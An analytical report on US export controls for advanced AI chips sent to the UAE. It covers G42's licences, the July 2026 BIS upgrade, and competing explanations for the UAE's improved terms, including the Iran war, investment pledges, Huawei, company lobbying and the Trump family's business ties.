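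The cost of a matching investment depends on whether it must match the whole campus or only the spending on chips. Epoch AI estimates that Stargate UAE will cost $37.9 billion for 1 gigawatt, so matching the full 5-gigawatt campus would take about $190 billion of American data centres. Matching chip spending dollar for dollar, at the assumed $50,000 per chip, would take $1.75 billion for G42's 35,000 chips, or $25 billion a year for all 500,000.

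Even the larger sums are investments, which the UAE would own and expect to profit from. Their cost is any extra return it could have earned elsewhere. If an Emirati fund made 6 percent a year on an American data centre when it could have made 7 percent elsewhere, each $1 billion invested would cost it $10 million a year. The UAE also already wanted some of these assets. MGX had joined OpenAI's American Stargate project in January 2025, four months before the agreement. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, openly promoted the arrangement. The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* quotes him promising to "continue to match in the US" what the company built at home.

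The official quoted by NDTV linked Emirati investment plans to the first licences, which went only to American companies. Abu Dhabi was therefore committing money partly to secure licences for chips that Oracle and others would control, which looks like a real concession.

The $1.4 trillion pledge is much larger and vaguer. Spread evenly over ten years, it comes to $140 billion a year, or about 26 percent of the UAE's annual GDP, which Fortune (2025) puts at roughly $540 billion. The full pledge is 40 times the $35 billion of direct investment that the White House says the UAE had in the United States in 2023, though that figure leaves out most holdings of shares and bonds. The UAE has large sovereign wealth funds and could move money from other assets, but it would still be hard to invest so much so quickly. As of October 2025, the UAE had not broken the pledge down into projects.

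Without such a list, it is hard to tell which deals count toward the pledge. The White House's examples from the May visit include a $4 billion aluminium smelter in Oklahoma and a $14.5 billion aircraft order by Etihad, an airline that would need to buy aircraft with or without the pledge. The largest figure the White House gives, $181 billion, is the expected contribution of a cloud computing programme to the UAE's own digital economy. The pledge helped the UAE's case for chips, according to Hawkins and colleagues, but its headline value is a poor measure of what the country gave up.

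### Who had to perform first

The order of events favoured Washington. The UAE made investment plans, then the Commerce Department issued licences, and only then could Nvidia ship. The side that acts first risks the other side stopping or asking for more. Abu Dhabi reduced that risk by committing money in stages. Some reports blamed the delay on Emirati slowness, but that slowness may have been deliberate, in which case each government was waiting for the other.

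G42 was less able to wait than the Commerce Department because it had already started building. It cleared the land five months before it had a licence, and each month of construction added to the money it would lose if the chips never came. The Commerce Department faced no similar loss. If Emirati investment stopped, the department could stop issuing licences, although it could not easily recover chips that had already arrived.

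The order in which the two sides had to meet their commitments is stronger evidence of American leverage than the 80/20 split or the size of the pledge. Washington appears to have enforced that order, the UAE disliked the delay this caused, and the Commerce Department decided when the delay would end. However, no public document sets out how much the UAE had to invest for each licence. If the terms were loose, Lutnick could ask for more each time, but the Emiratis could also argue that they had already done enough.

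When Otaiba announced the first delivery, he said the UAE was "all in on American tech" and was "not hedging". Doubts about the UAE's ties to China had helped hold up the licences, and he may have judged that reassuring Washington would bring more chips than threatening to turn to Huawei. It was still an odd thing for a buyer to say, because he was telling the seller that the UAE was not looking elsewhere while most of its chips were still to come.

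## What did Washington lift in July 2026, and what did it keep?

Since 10 July 2026, G42, Core42, Emirati government agencies and eight American technology companies have been able to receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without an export licence. Other buyers in the country still need one. The approval for G42 and Core42 lasts only 270 days, until 6 April 2027, unless BIS extends it. BIS wants both to be American companies by then. G42's executives have discussed selling a majority stake to American companies, but no deal had become public by early December.

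### A better country group, but not for chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the UAE out of Country Groups D:3 and D:4 and added it to A:5, the most favoured group. Much of the benefit is unrelated to AI, and the package that covers chips also gives the UAE's armed forces a good deal. Under a licence exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, exporters can ship many controlled goods to A:5 countries without applying for a licence if they meet set conditions and keep records. For approved recipients in the UAE, these goods include military items, some commercial satellites and equipment for oil and gas, desalination and nuclear power. According to BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the change also ends restrictions on supporting the country's drone programmes.

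BIS exempts A:5 countries from chip licensing, so it had to make an exception to keep the requirement for the UAE. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* explains that the new country group does not by itself lift the licensing requirement for chip exports. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS named the UAE in the regulation for the less powerful controlled chips. For the most powerful, it announced in its explanatory comments that it would keep enforcing the requirement. An enforcement policy is easier to drop than a regulation, so in July the control on the most powerful chips had the weaker legal basis.

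The Federal Register notice contains the list of approved recipients:

| Recipient | AI chips without a licence? | STA? | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None set |
| G42 (with G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None set |
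| MGX | No, but BIS promises favourable review | No | – |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | No | No | – |

A seller can sell without a licence only if the final recipient and all end users are on the list. State-owned companies are excluded, which matters because the state owns many of the largest businesses in the UAE. The telecoms company e&, which kept working with Huawei, would have to apply for a licence. The approval for government agencies doesn't cover their contractors.

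American companies also got better terms than G42. Microsoft can use STA to import thermal cameras to guard its data centres, but G42 can't, even though it can import any number of Nvidia's best chips.

### How other companies can apply

A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS then has five days to notify the applicant.

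This is quicker than an ordinary licence application, and the Defense and Energy Departments lose their formal role. BIS also has not published requirements like those in its validated end-user programme. It may ask for similar information privately, but the Commerce Secretary can now approve a company with less outside scrutiny.

BIS singled out MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, saying it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for chips and servers going to the UAE. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* notes that MGX is not an approved entity, so BIS can still limit quantities and attach conditions. But BIS did not ask MGX to become American. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both MGX and G42, so if G42 lost its approval, he might still be able to obtain chips through MGX. That slightly weakens the threat of withdrawing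 G42's approval.

### What G42 has to do by April 2027

BIS did not define "become U.S. companies". It could mean registering in the United States, moving the headquarters there or selling most of the shares to Americans. G42 would have to give up much more under some of these readings than others. For example, it could register a holding company in Delaware within days while Emiratis kept every share.

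BIS describes the eight American companies as "U.S.-headquartered", and it decides whether a buyer counts as Chinese by where the buyer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. If BIS applied the same test here, a new American subsidiary of G42's present owner would not count as American. Emirati officials have gone further and promised that American investors will own most of G42, according to Just Security.

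BIS wrote that if the two companies have not become American by the deadline, they can apply through the same 30-day procedure as anyone else. The Commerce Secretary could then approve an Emirati-owned G42. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, which relays a Bloomberg report, however, describes a change of corporate structure as necessary for continued licence-free access.

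American ownership would not guarantee the companies approval either. Under a note to the list, their authorisation expires automatically on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, "absent subsequent notice by BIS", whoever owns them by then. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) gives the expiry date as 10 April, but the published rule gives 6 April.

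Expiry would stop new licence-free shipments but would not remove chips already in the country, so G42 has a reason to buy early. However, it can only use as many chips as it has room and power for. Based on Just Security's estimate of power use, the campus's first two buildings could hold about 70,000 chips. Chips also lose value in storage, so stockpiling several years' supply would be an expensive way to escape the deadline.

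### The talks with American investors

The Wall Street Journal reported in July that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). In early September, Bloomberg reported that G42 was in exploratory talks to raise billions of dollars, according to Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026). The next day it reported that executives had discussed selling a majority stake to American companies. The options included bringing in an American majority shareholder or setting up a new company in the United States. G42 had made no final decision and declined to comment on the talks.

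G42 could raise money from American investors without selling them a majority. Suppose, for illustration, that G42 is worth $20 billion and American investors already own 10 percent. If they bought existing shares, they would need just over $8 billion to pass 50 percent, and the money would go to the sellers. If G42 issued new shares instead, the investment would also increase the company's value, so the Americans would need just over $16 billion. A fundraising round of a few billion dollars would leave Emirati owners in charge.

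TNW observes that an American majority owner of G42, which the UAE president's brother chairs, would draw scrutiny in both Washington and Abu Dhabi. Microsoft already owns a minority stake, but nothing public suggests that it wants control. An American investment firm could buy the shares with money from Gulf funds, which might satisfy a legal definition of American ownership while leaving most of the economic interest in the Gulf. G42 could also sell most of its shares but keep a special class with extra votes for its present owners. BIS's undefined phrase leaves room for such arrangements, so the terms of any sale will be more informative than the percentage sold.

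### Is access nearly unrestricted?

Just Security describes the result as "near-unfettered access" for the Emirati government and G42, which can now buy millions of chips without the earlier security conditions. Law firms stress the remaining limits. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* argues that BIS widened access to exceptions but still has to approve recipients by name, and that press reports were wrong to describe the new rule as removing licensing requirements. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) calls the chip access "limited to approved entities".

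The law firms are right about the law, but Just Security is closer to the truth about the number of chips, because the list includes Microsoft, Oracle, OpenAI and G42, the main companies behind the UAE's large AI projects. BIS set no annual limit for these buyers, although the May 2025 plan had reportedly capped the whole country at 500,000 chips a year. A smaller Emirati company that wants a few hundred chips still has to apply.

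In its paperwork estimate, BIS expects the whole change, including the non-AI goods, to save only about 50 licence applications a year, out of tens of thousands. But a single chip licence can cover a data centre worth billions of dollars, so removing the need for a few dozen can free a very large amount of trade.

Approval does not override BIS's separate rules on dangerous end uses and blacklisted users. For example, a seller would still need a licence if it knew that G42 would pass the chips to a company on the Entity List. These rules apply to everyone and are much less intrusive than a licence requirement, because the seller has to judge what it knows and BIS may learn of a problem only after delivery.

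It is harder to tell whether the July list barred Chinese customers who rent chips remotely. If renters counted as end users, no Chinese customer could use licence-free chips in the UAE, because none is on the list. But the same rule would let Core42 rent out its new chips only to government agencies and a handful of large companies, which BIS is very unlikely to have intended. In November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also presented its restrictions on remote access as new. The July list therefore probably controlled who could own and operate the chips but not everyone who rented time on them.

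### What happened to the earlier conditions

| Earlier safeguard | Status after July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licensed quantity, such as G42's 35,000 chips | No limit for listed buyers |
| Reported ban on training models for Chinese customers at a Microsoft site | Lapsed as a licence condition; the November rule restricts large-scale supply to Chinese companies |
| Reported ban on certain foreign staff at that site | Lapsed as a licence condition |
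| Security and reporting requirements in G42's 2025 licence | Apparently lapsed |
| Microsoft's assurance agreement with G42 | A separate contract, so still binding unless the companies change it |
| G42's own security and monitoring systems | In place only as long as G42 keeps them, unless another agreement requires them |
| General end-use and end-user rules | Still in force |

Crowell & Moring's *BIS Eases Export Controls on the UAE* (2026) advised exporters to check whether they could restructure existing licensed shipments to use an exception, so companies had a legal way to leave some of the old arrangements.

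The surviving safeguards depend heavily on the companies. The assurance agreement covers Microsoft's technology, but G42 can now buy chips directly from Nvidia. G42 had also agreed to give American officials a shared view of who was using its data centres. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) reports that Jacob Helberg told Congress in February that this would give officials "total transparency", but he also called it voluntary. After April 2027, G42's incentive to continue will depend on whether its next approval comes with conditions.

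The two governments may have a private agreement that preserves some of the old requirements. BIS cites the UAE's "commitment to preventing the diversion and misuse" of American technology but does not say what the UAE must do. Just Security found no new security commitments. The UAE reaffirmed its 2025 matching-investment promise.

### The reaction in Congress

Four days after the change took effect, the House Foreign Affairs Committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. Members of both parties criticised gaps in export enforcement, according to Legis1, and Kessler called his enforcement unit overburdened. Their complaints went beyond the UAE. The hearing produced the first official confirmation that Nvidia had begun shipping its H200 chips to China.

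Two Democrats on the committee, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 19 August to ask what the UAE had done to show that it no longer posed a diversion risk, and whether State, Energy and Defense had approved the change (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026). They also requested the text of any agreements with the UAE and asked about the Trump family's business ties to Sheikh Tahnoon. The letter overstates the severity of the UAE's old status by associating groups D:3 and D:4 with American arms embargoes, which belong to D:5. But the two Democrats were right to ask what changed in the UAE, because BIS has published no evidence that diversion has fallen.

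Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). They could pass a bill restoring the licence requirement, but President Trump could veto it, and overriding the veto would require two-thirds of both houses. A direct reversal is therefore unlikely unless many Republicans join them. Congress is more likely to succeed through the budget, because a president finds it harder to veto a spending bill that his own agencies need. Kessler has asked for $215 million more for BIS, and lawmakers could attach conditions to the money, such as inspections in the UAE or regular reports on G42's customers.

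Committee chairs will also be able to subpoena documents that Kamlager-Dove and Meeks could only request. The new Congress will have about three months before G42's April deadline. If BIS won't renew G42's approval during an investigation, the approval will expire without Congress having to reverse it. The eight American companies face less risk because their approvals have no end date.

BIS can undo the change without Congress. It issued the rule without a public comment period, as the law allows for export controls, and could amend the list just as quickly under Trump or his successor.

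### Is American ownership a bigger concession?

If Americans gain real control of G42, Abu Dhabi would give up more than it did under all the licence conditions combined. The conditions restricted some customers and staff and made G42 report to a foreign government, but its Emirati owners still chose its strategy and kept most of its profits. A majority owner could replace the board, sell parts of the business or stop G42 from building an Arabic-language model that loses money. An American parent would also be directly subject to American courts and investigators. G42 could drop a licence condition once it no longer needed the licence, but it could regain its independence only if the new owners agreed to sell.

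Abu Dhabi would be paid for the shares, so at a fair price the present owners would lose control of the company but not wealth. By contrast, nobody paid G42 directly for lost customers or the cost of compliance. G42 had also welcomed American investors long before July, but it probably did not want to stop being an Emirati company, since Abu Dhabi had spent years building it into a national champion.

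A sale that left control unchanged would be a much smaller concession. If G42 created an American holding company but its present owners kept voting control, Abu Dhabi would give up little and also escape the old licence conditions, which would be a poor trade for Washington. Even real American ownership would not replace every safeguard, because an American owner could be as eager as an Emirati owner to serve Chinese customers, which a licence could forbid.

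American shareholders would give G42 some protection, because they would lose money if Washington cut it off and could lobby against a cutoff. TNW overstates that protection when it argues that ownership "converts a licence into a property right". Even the eight American companies depend on a list that BIS can amend, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to the best models of Anthropic, an American company.

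The order of events was also better for the UAE than in 2025, when Abu Dhabi had to produce investment plans before the Commerce Department issued licences. In July 2026, Washington removed the licence requirement first and gave G42 nine months to change its ownership. G42 can buy chips during those months while its owners negotiate a sale. By early December, G42 had not publicly committed to a sale.

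## Why did the UAE's terms improve?

Emirati support in the war with Iran is the best-supported explanation for the July 2026 upgrade. BIS gave it as a reason, the package covered military goods as well as chips, and Saudi Arabia, which also has money and energy, got no such upgrade. Emirati investment and American fears about Huawei better explain the looser terms of 2025. Cheap power explains little of the 2026 upgrade, because Iranian attacks had by then made the UAE a riskier and more expensive place to build. Sheikh Tahnoon had business dealings with the Trump family, but no public evidence shows that these dealings changed the decision.

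The terms improved in two steps, which may have had different causes. In 2025 Washington agreed to large chip sales and, six months later, licensed G42 to buy in its own name. In 2026 it dropped the licence requirement for G42 and other named buyers. The six explanations below differ on when terms should improve and for whom.

| Possible reason | What one would expect if it mattered most |
|---|---|
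| The UAE might turn to Chinese suppliers | Terms improve as Huawei's offer improves, above all for countries tempted to accept it |
| Emirati capital | Terms improve when money arrives, for any state that brings enough |
| Cheap power and fast construction | Terms improve as the site becomes more valuable |
| Support in the war with Iran | Terms improve after February 2026 and cover military goods too |
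| Pressure from American companies | American companies do best, wherever they have large projects |
| The Trump family's business ties | Sheikh Tahnoon's companies get favours that are hard to explain otherwise |

### Saudi Arabia got the same licence but no upgrade

Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, began work in 2025. Its approval that November matched G42's, covering up to 35,000 GB300 chips with the same security and reporting conditions. The Commerce Department announced both approvals while Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman was visiting Washington, according to Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN*. G42 had been waiting since May, so the Saudi visit may have influenced when G42 got its licence.

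Humain also promised not to buy equipment from China's Huawei. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said in October 2025 that this was among the detailed guarantees he had given American officials. "In our case, I will never do that," he said in Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). The promise was probably much easier for Humain than breaking with China was for G42, because Humain was only months old and had little equipment to replace.

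Until July 2026 the Saudis were doing about as well as the Emiratis. Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025, according to Just Security, five months before the UAE announced its first delivery to G42. But Humain had won less relative to its ambitions. It had talked of 600,000 chips over three years, and its licence covered 17.5 percent of an average year's supply under that plan, compared with 35 percent of a year's supply for G42.

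Saudi Arabia has continued to get American chips without an upgrade. AMD processors went into service there in August 2026, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Humain also uses chips from Nvidia and Qualcomm and has signed a long-term agreement with Microsoft, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle*. In October it added 84 megawatts to its plans with Nvidia, including 50 for an unnamed American customer (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). Based on Just Security's estimate of power use, 84 megawatts would run about 29,000 GB300s.

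But most of these sales still need a licence. Saudi Arabia is in Country Group D:4, where the UAE used to be, and a BIS rule of November 2026 kept the licence requirement for that group. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists no change that improves Saudi Arabia's treatment, and no Saudi upgrade had become public by early December. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to ask for what the UAE got, and doubts that Washington can keep favouring the UAE over both.

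The comparison with Saudi Arabia is limited because the UAE started earlier, had a much larger campus under construction with American partners, and had reportedly promised to put G42 mostly in American hands. Saudi Arabia's failure to win an upgrade suggests that money and energy weren't enough, but it doesn't prove that they had no effect.

### What Huawei could have supplied

The strength of the UAE's Chinese alternative depended on how many chips Huawei could make and was willing to export.

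Huawei had very few AI chips to export in 2025. A senior American official estimated that it could make only 200,000 that year, all for use in China. Huawei did approach buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia, but it offered a few thousand of its older Ascend 910B processors and kept the better 910C for Chinese customers, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Huawei Seeks to Export Ascend 910B AI Chips*. Firstpost's *Huawei eyes AI chip foothold in foreign markets* reports that one target, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, had shown no interest, and that Huawei admitted its chips were at least one generation behind Nvidia's.

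Huawei planned to make 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, double the 2025 figure, Asia Times reports. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, somewhat more than the American official's estimate, but the difference doesn't change the conclusion. The Council on Foreign Relations cites researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek who found that a 910C performs 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100. A GB300 does about two and a half times as many 16-bit calculations as an H100, so all 600,000 Huawei chips would equal roughly 144,000 GB300s (600,000 × 0.6 ÷ 2.5). Even if China had sent all of them to Abu Dhabi, the UAE would have received less than a third of the computing power in the 500,000 chips a year that Washington was considering.

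The actual offer was much smaller. A 910C combines two 910B processors, so a 910B has perhaps half the computing power. Three thousand 910Bs, the number Huawei reportedly discussed with Malaysia, would match about 360 GB300s, or 1 percent of what G42's first licence allowed.

Using a different method, Epoch AI similarly estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main limit is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. The estimate allows for stockpiled and smuggled supplies. More money from the Gulf could not have fixed that shortage quickly.

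Huawei's offer improved late in 2026, after the July upgrade. In September the company was preparing to present its Ascend 960 chip, due on sale in 2027, and was exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). On 30 November it opened a cloud service based on its Ascend 950 to overseas customers, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Renting Huawei's chips over a network would do little for G42, which wants to fill its own buildings and sell the computing power to others.

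Still, American officials may have acted on what they feared Huawei would do later. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister said that Huawei's chips would power a national AI project. David Sacks, the White House adviser, publicised the remark the next day to justify scrapping the Biden administration's worldwide chip rule. The deputy minister's office later retracted it, and Huawei told Fortune (2025) that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. The Exchange Asia's *Huawei Pursues AI Chip Exports to Middle East and Asia* reports that by July, officials aligned with the administration were arguing that the United States had to sell quickly, before Huawei won long-term customers.

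The argument works much less well for 2026. Malaysia and Thailand should have done well if Washington had been rewarding countries that might otherwise choose Huawei, but in November 2026 BIS imposed a chip licence requirement on both, citing the risk of diversion. Saudi Arabia also had long-standing AI collaborations with Huawei, and in 2025 it was still unclear whether its data and AI authority would take Huawei's 910B chip. Washington instead upgraded the UAE, which had by then publicly committed itself to American technology.

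Washington had also made Huawei's Ascend chips riskier to buy. In 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using them anywhere in the world could violate American export controls.

### Emirati money

Money clearly mattered in 2025, when the first licences followed Emirati plans for matching investment.

BIS cited investment again when it loosened the rules in July 2026. It wrote in the Federal Register that the UAE was a major source of foreign direct investment "valued at over $1 trillion", in sectors including AI, aviation, metals and energy. That is almost 30 times the White House's figure for Emirati direct investment in 2023, which was $35 billion. The UAE cannot have invested the difference in three years, so BIS was probably counting pledges, holdings of shares and bonds, or both. Its use of such a generous figure suggests that it wanted readers to believe the money was important.

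Emirati investors can also put their money elsewhere. MGX recently increased its investment in a Paris data centre project anchored by Mistral, a French AI company. Just Security describes such deals as a sign that Gulf investors want options outside the American and Chinese systems. American AI companies looking for billions of dollars have reason to stay on good terms with those investors, and MGX already backs both OpenAI and Anthropic.

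Two facts count against money as the main cause in 2026. First, Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion in May 2025 and raised that to almost $1 trillion during the crown prince's November visit, yet it remained in its old export group. Second, Washington stopped asking for investment first. In July the UAE only reaffirmed its earlier promise to match data centres at home with data centres in America, and Just Security found it unclear what the United States had received in return. If the administration had been selling access for money, it would normally have asked for more.

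Without capital, the UAE would hardly have been discussing a 5-gigawatt campus. But several Gulf states could have met that requirement, so capital alone doesn't explain why the UAE's terms improved.

### The site became riskier

Before the war, the Gulf's appeal as a data center location came from cheap energy, available land and governments that could approve large projects quickly. The speed advantage was small, about two months for a 100-megawatt site. Power is also less plentiful than the campus plans suggest. At full capacity, the campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

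The war then made data centres military targets. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. That month, Iran's Revolutionary Guards declared facilities in the region linked to 18 American technology companies "legitimate targets". The list included Microsoft, Oracle and Cisco, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026). Oracle and Cisco are partners in Stargate UAE.

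In April Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE by name. They released a video with what they said was a map of the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war (The Straits Times). In July, at about the time of the upgrade, a ceasefire collapsed and Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

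Emirati officials began to rethink the campus soon after the first attacks. Six people told Reuters about the revised plans, and four of them said that the project would probably become a network of data centres across the country. The first gigawatt is expected to stay where it is, with added protection. Officials are considering several measures:

- They may build some facilities underground, and put those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains in the north and northeast.
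- They are adding interceptors for drones and missiles, along with electronic jamming equipment.
- They will probably use blast-resistant concrete and install more backup power and cooling.

G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review. OpenAI said it was making "good progress". Neither denied the dispersal plan, and Reuters could not find out how close officials were to a final version or what it would cost.

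Dispersal would limit the damage from any single strike, but it has disadvantages. Each site would need a grid connection, cooling, guards and air defence. Training a very large model is easier when all the chips are close together, so scattered sites would be better suited to running finished models than to training new ones. American inspectors, who could once have counted most of G42's chips in one place, would have to travel around the country to count them.

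The Just Security article, two of whose authors have published a model of data centre economics, concludes that returns on data centres in the UAE are likely to fall below those in the United States. It assumes a six-month construction delay, a 10 percent rise in building costs other than computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5 percent of capital spending a year. For Stargate UAE, which Epoch AI expects to cost $37.9 billion, the insurance alone would cost about $190 million a year. The delay would probably cost more. Six months without a gigawatt of capacity would cost roughly $2.5 billion if the Carnegie Endowment's estimate for American sites also holds in the UAE.

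These assumptions are fairly mild for a country under missile attack. They leave out the direct cost of a hit and the difficulty of persuading engineers to move to a war zone. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15 percent of the UAE's AI workers were educated in the country, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia. The Emirati state, however, does not invest only for profit and may accept a lower return to become an AI power, while American companies have less reason to do so.

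Cheap power and quick construction help explain why American companies wanted to build in the UAE in 2025, but they can't explain why the country's terms improved in July 2026. If the quality of the site had driven the bargaining, the terms should have worsened in 2026, or at least stopped improving.

### Support in the war with Iran

The same war made the UAE more useful to Washington. In explaining the new rule, BIS wrote that the UAE had "played a key role advancing U.S. interests during Operation Epic Fury", the American name for the campaign against Iran, and that better access to military items would help the Emirati armed forces support American interests in the region. Reuters made the same connection on the day of the announcement, describing the UAE's "increasingly important role" in American strategy towards Iran (Freifeld, 2026, in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips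 and military equipment*).

The package's contents fit this explanation well. It eased the supply of military equipment and ended restrictions on support for the country's drone programmes, neither of which would have been necessary if the aim were only to build data centres. The timing fits too. Washington named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024 but kept the chip licence requirement for another 22 months, dropping it less than five months after the war began.

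The UAE's better terms are easier to understand as a favour to an ally at war than as a reward for improved export controls. BIS did praise those controls, but Washington made an exception for the UAE, which is the only country in Group A:5 that belongs to none of the multilateral export control regimes, according to Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026). Governments use these regimes to agree on what to control and to share information about suspicious buyers.

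The war may not explain why the UAE's terms improved. A government that wanted to help the UAE for other reasons would still have mentioned the war, because it is the most respectable reason available. BIS did not say what the UAE had done, or how its help compared with Saudi Arabia's. Israel fought alongside the United States and is not in Group A:5 either, though this is weaker evidence because Israel was already exempt from the chip licence requirement through another group.

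The upgrade may also have been partly a way to compensate the UAE for Iran's attacks, by giving it the chips it had been asking for since 2023. Iran attacked its Gulf neighbours because they hosted American forces, and Daniel Benaim, a former American official, called the conflict an "economic earthquake" for states that had sold themselves as safe havens. Just Security reports that Emirati leaders were increasingly frustrated with the United States by early summer.

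### Pressure from American companies

American companies had wanted easier exports for years. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, lobbied for more chip approvals for G42 and other partners in the region, according to a New York Times report relayed by The Decoder. Nvidia's Jensen Huang was reportedly frustrated by the delays in 2025. Under President Biden, G42 could sell Microsoft's services but could not run the chips behind them. This arrangement suited Microsoft but was much less attractive to companies that wanted to sell to G42 directly.

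In July, eight of the companies won better terms than G42. BIS's November rule followed the same pattern. It required licences for chips going to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, but largely exempted companies with American headquarters, as long as the seller reports the shipments. American operators seem to have persuaded Washington that they should be able to build almost anywhere, or Washington already believed it.

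Company pressure doesn't explain why the UAE got an upgrade and Saudi Arabia didn't. Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Microsoft all do business with Humain, so a Saudi upgrade would have helped them too. Nvidia also had less need of any particular customer in 2026, when computing power was scarce and other buyers would have taken the chips. And a rule written to benefit the eight companies could have exempted them without also exempting G42 and the Emirati armed forces. The companies' lobbying probably shaped the list and helped overcome resistance inside the US government, where security officials had worried about both Gulf states' ties to Beijing.

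### The Trump family's business ties

Two dealings connect Sheikh Tahnoon with World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff.

The first possible explanation is a share purchase. According to Just Security, Sheikh Tahnoon bought a stake worth half a billion dollars before the Commerce Department approved chips for G42 in November 2025. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, says the stake was 49 percent and the purchase was secret.

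The second involves MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoon chairs. According to CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), MGX invested $2 billion in Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and paid in USD1, a digital token that World Liberty issues and promises to redeem for a dollar. The issuer of such a token normally invests the dollars it receives and keeps the interest. At an assumed 4 percent, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year for as long as the holder kept the tokens. MGX's use of USD1 was therefore worth a lot to World Liberty, though MGX could have paid in ordinary dollars.

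Warren infers that the money bought policy. She called the July rule "corrupt", and she and other Senate Democrats asked for hearings on whether the investments had influenced decisions on chips and arms sales. She also said, citing the president's financial disclosure, that he had made $263 million in connection with the stake. Just Security writes more cautiously that the ties "may also have helped".

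The White House has said the president's assets are in a trust managed by his children and that he has no conflict of interest. World Liberty has denied that the stake had anything to do with decisions about chips. CNBC found no evidence in the rule that the dealings had influenced it, but this only weakly supports the denials, because an agency would be unlikely to record such influence in a published regulation.

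The order of events does not show why the terms improved. The purchase of the stake came before the approvals, as expected if it was a payment for them, but any such payment worked slowly. G42 waited six months after the May 2025 agreement for a licence to buy only about a third of the chips it had sought for a single year, and it got wider access only after a war had begun. The war, the lobbying, the investment talks and the business deals all overlapped, so picking the right two dates can make almost any of them look like the cause.

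The Saudi case doesn't clearly test this explanation either. The Trump Organization has licensed its name to a Saudi developer's projects, and the investment firm of Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law, took $2 billion from the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. If business with the family leads to better chip terms, it is unclear why those connections did not help Humain as much. One possible answer is that the World Liberty stake, though smaller than the Saudi fund's $2 billion, was a more direct tie to the president.

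The sentence promising MGX a favourable review deserves an explanation more than any other part of the rule, and BIS gave no reason for it. The reason may be innocent, since MGX is a large investor in American AI and Washington wanted it to keep investing. Internal records showing who asked for the sentence, and whether licensing officials objected, would be much better evidence of influence than the dates are. Senators have good reason to ask for those records even without proof of a bargain, because Sheikh Tahnoon was doing business with the president's family while his company needed permission from the US government.

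### Why offer better terms for a riskier site?

The UAE got better terms even though its site had become riskier, which in the standard bargaining model should leave both sides with less to share. Its terms improved because the two governments were bargaining over much more than data centres. Washington needed Emirati support in a war, and losing that support would have harmed it far more in 2026 than in 2024. Washington's alternative to a deal had therefore become worse, although the war had not improved the campus itself.

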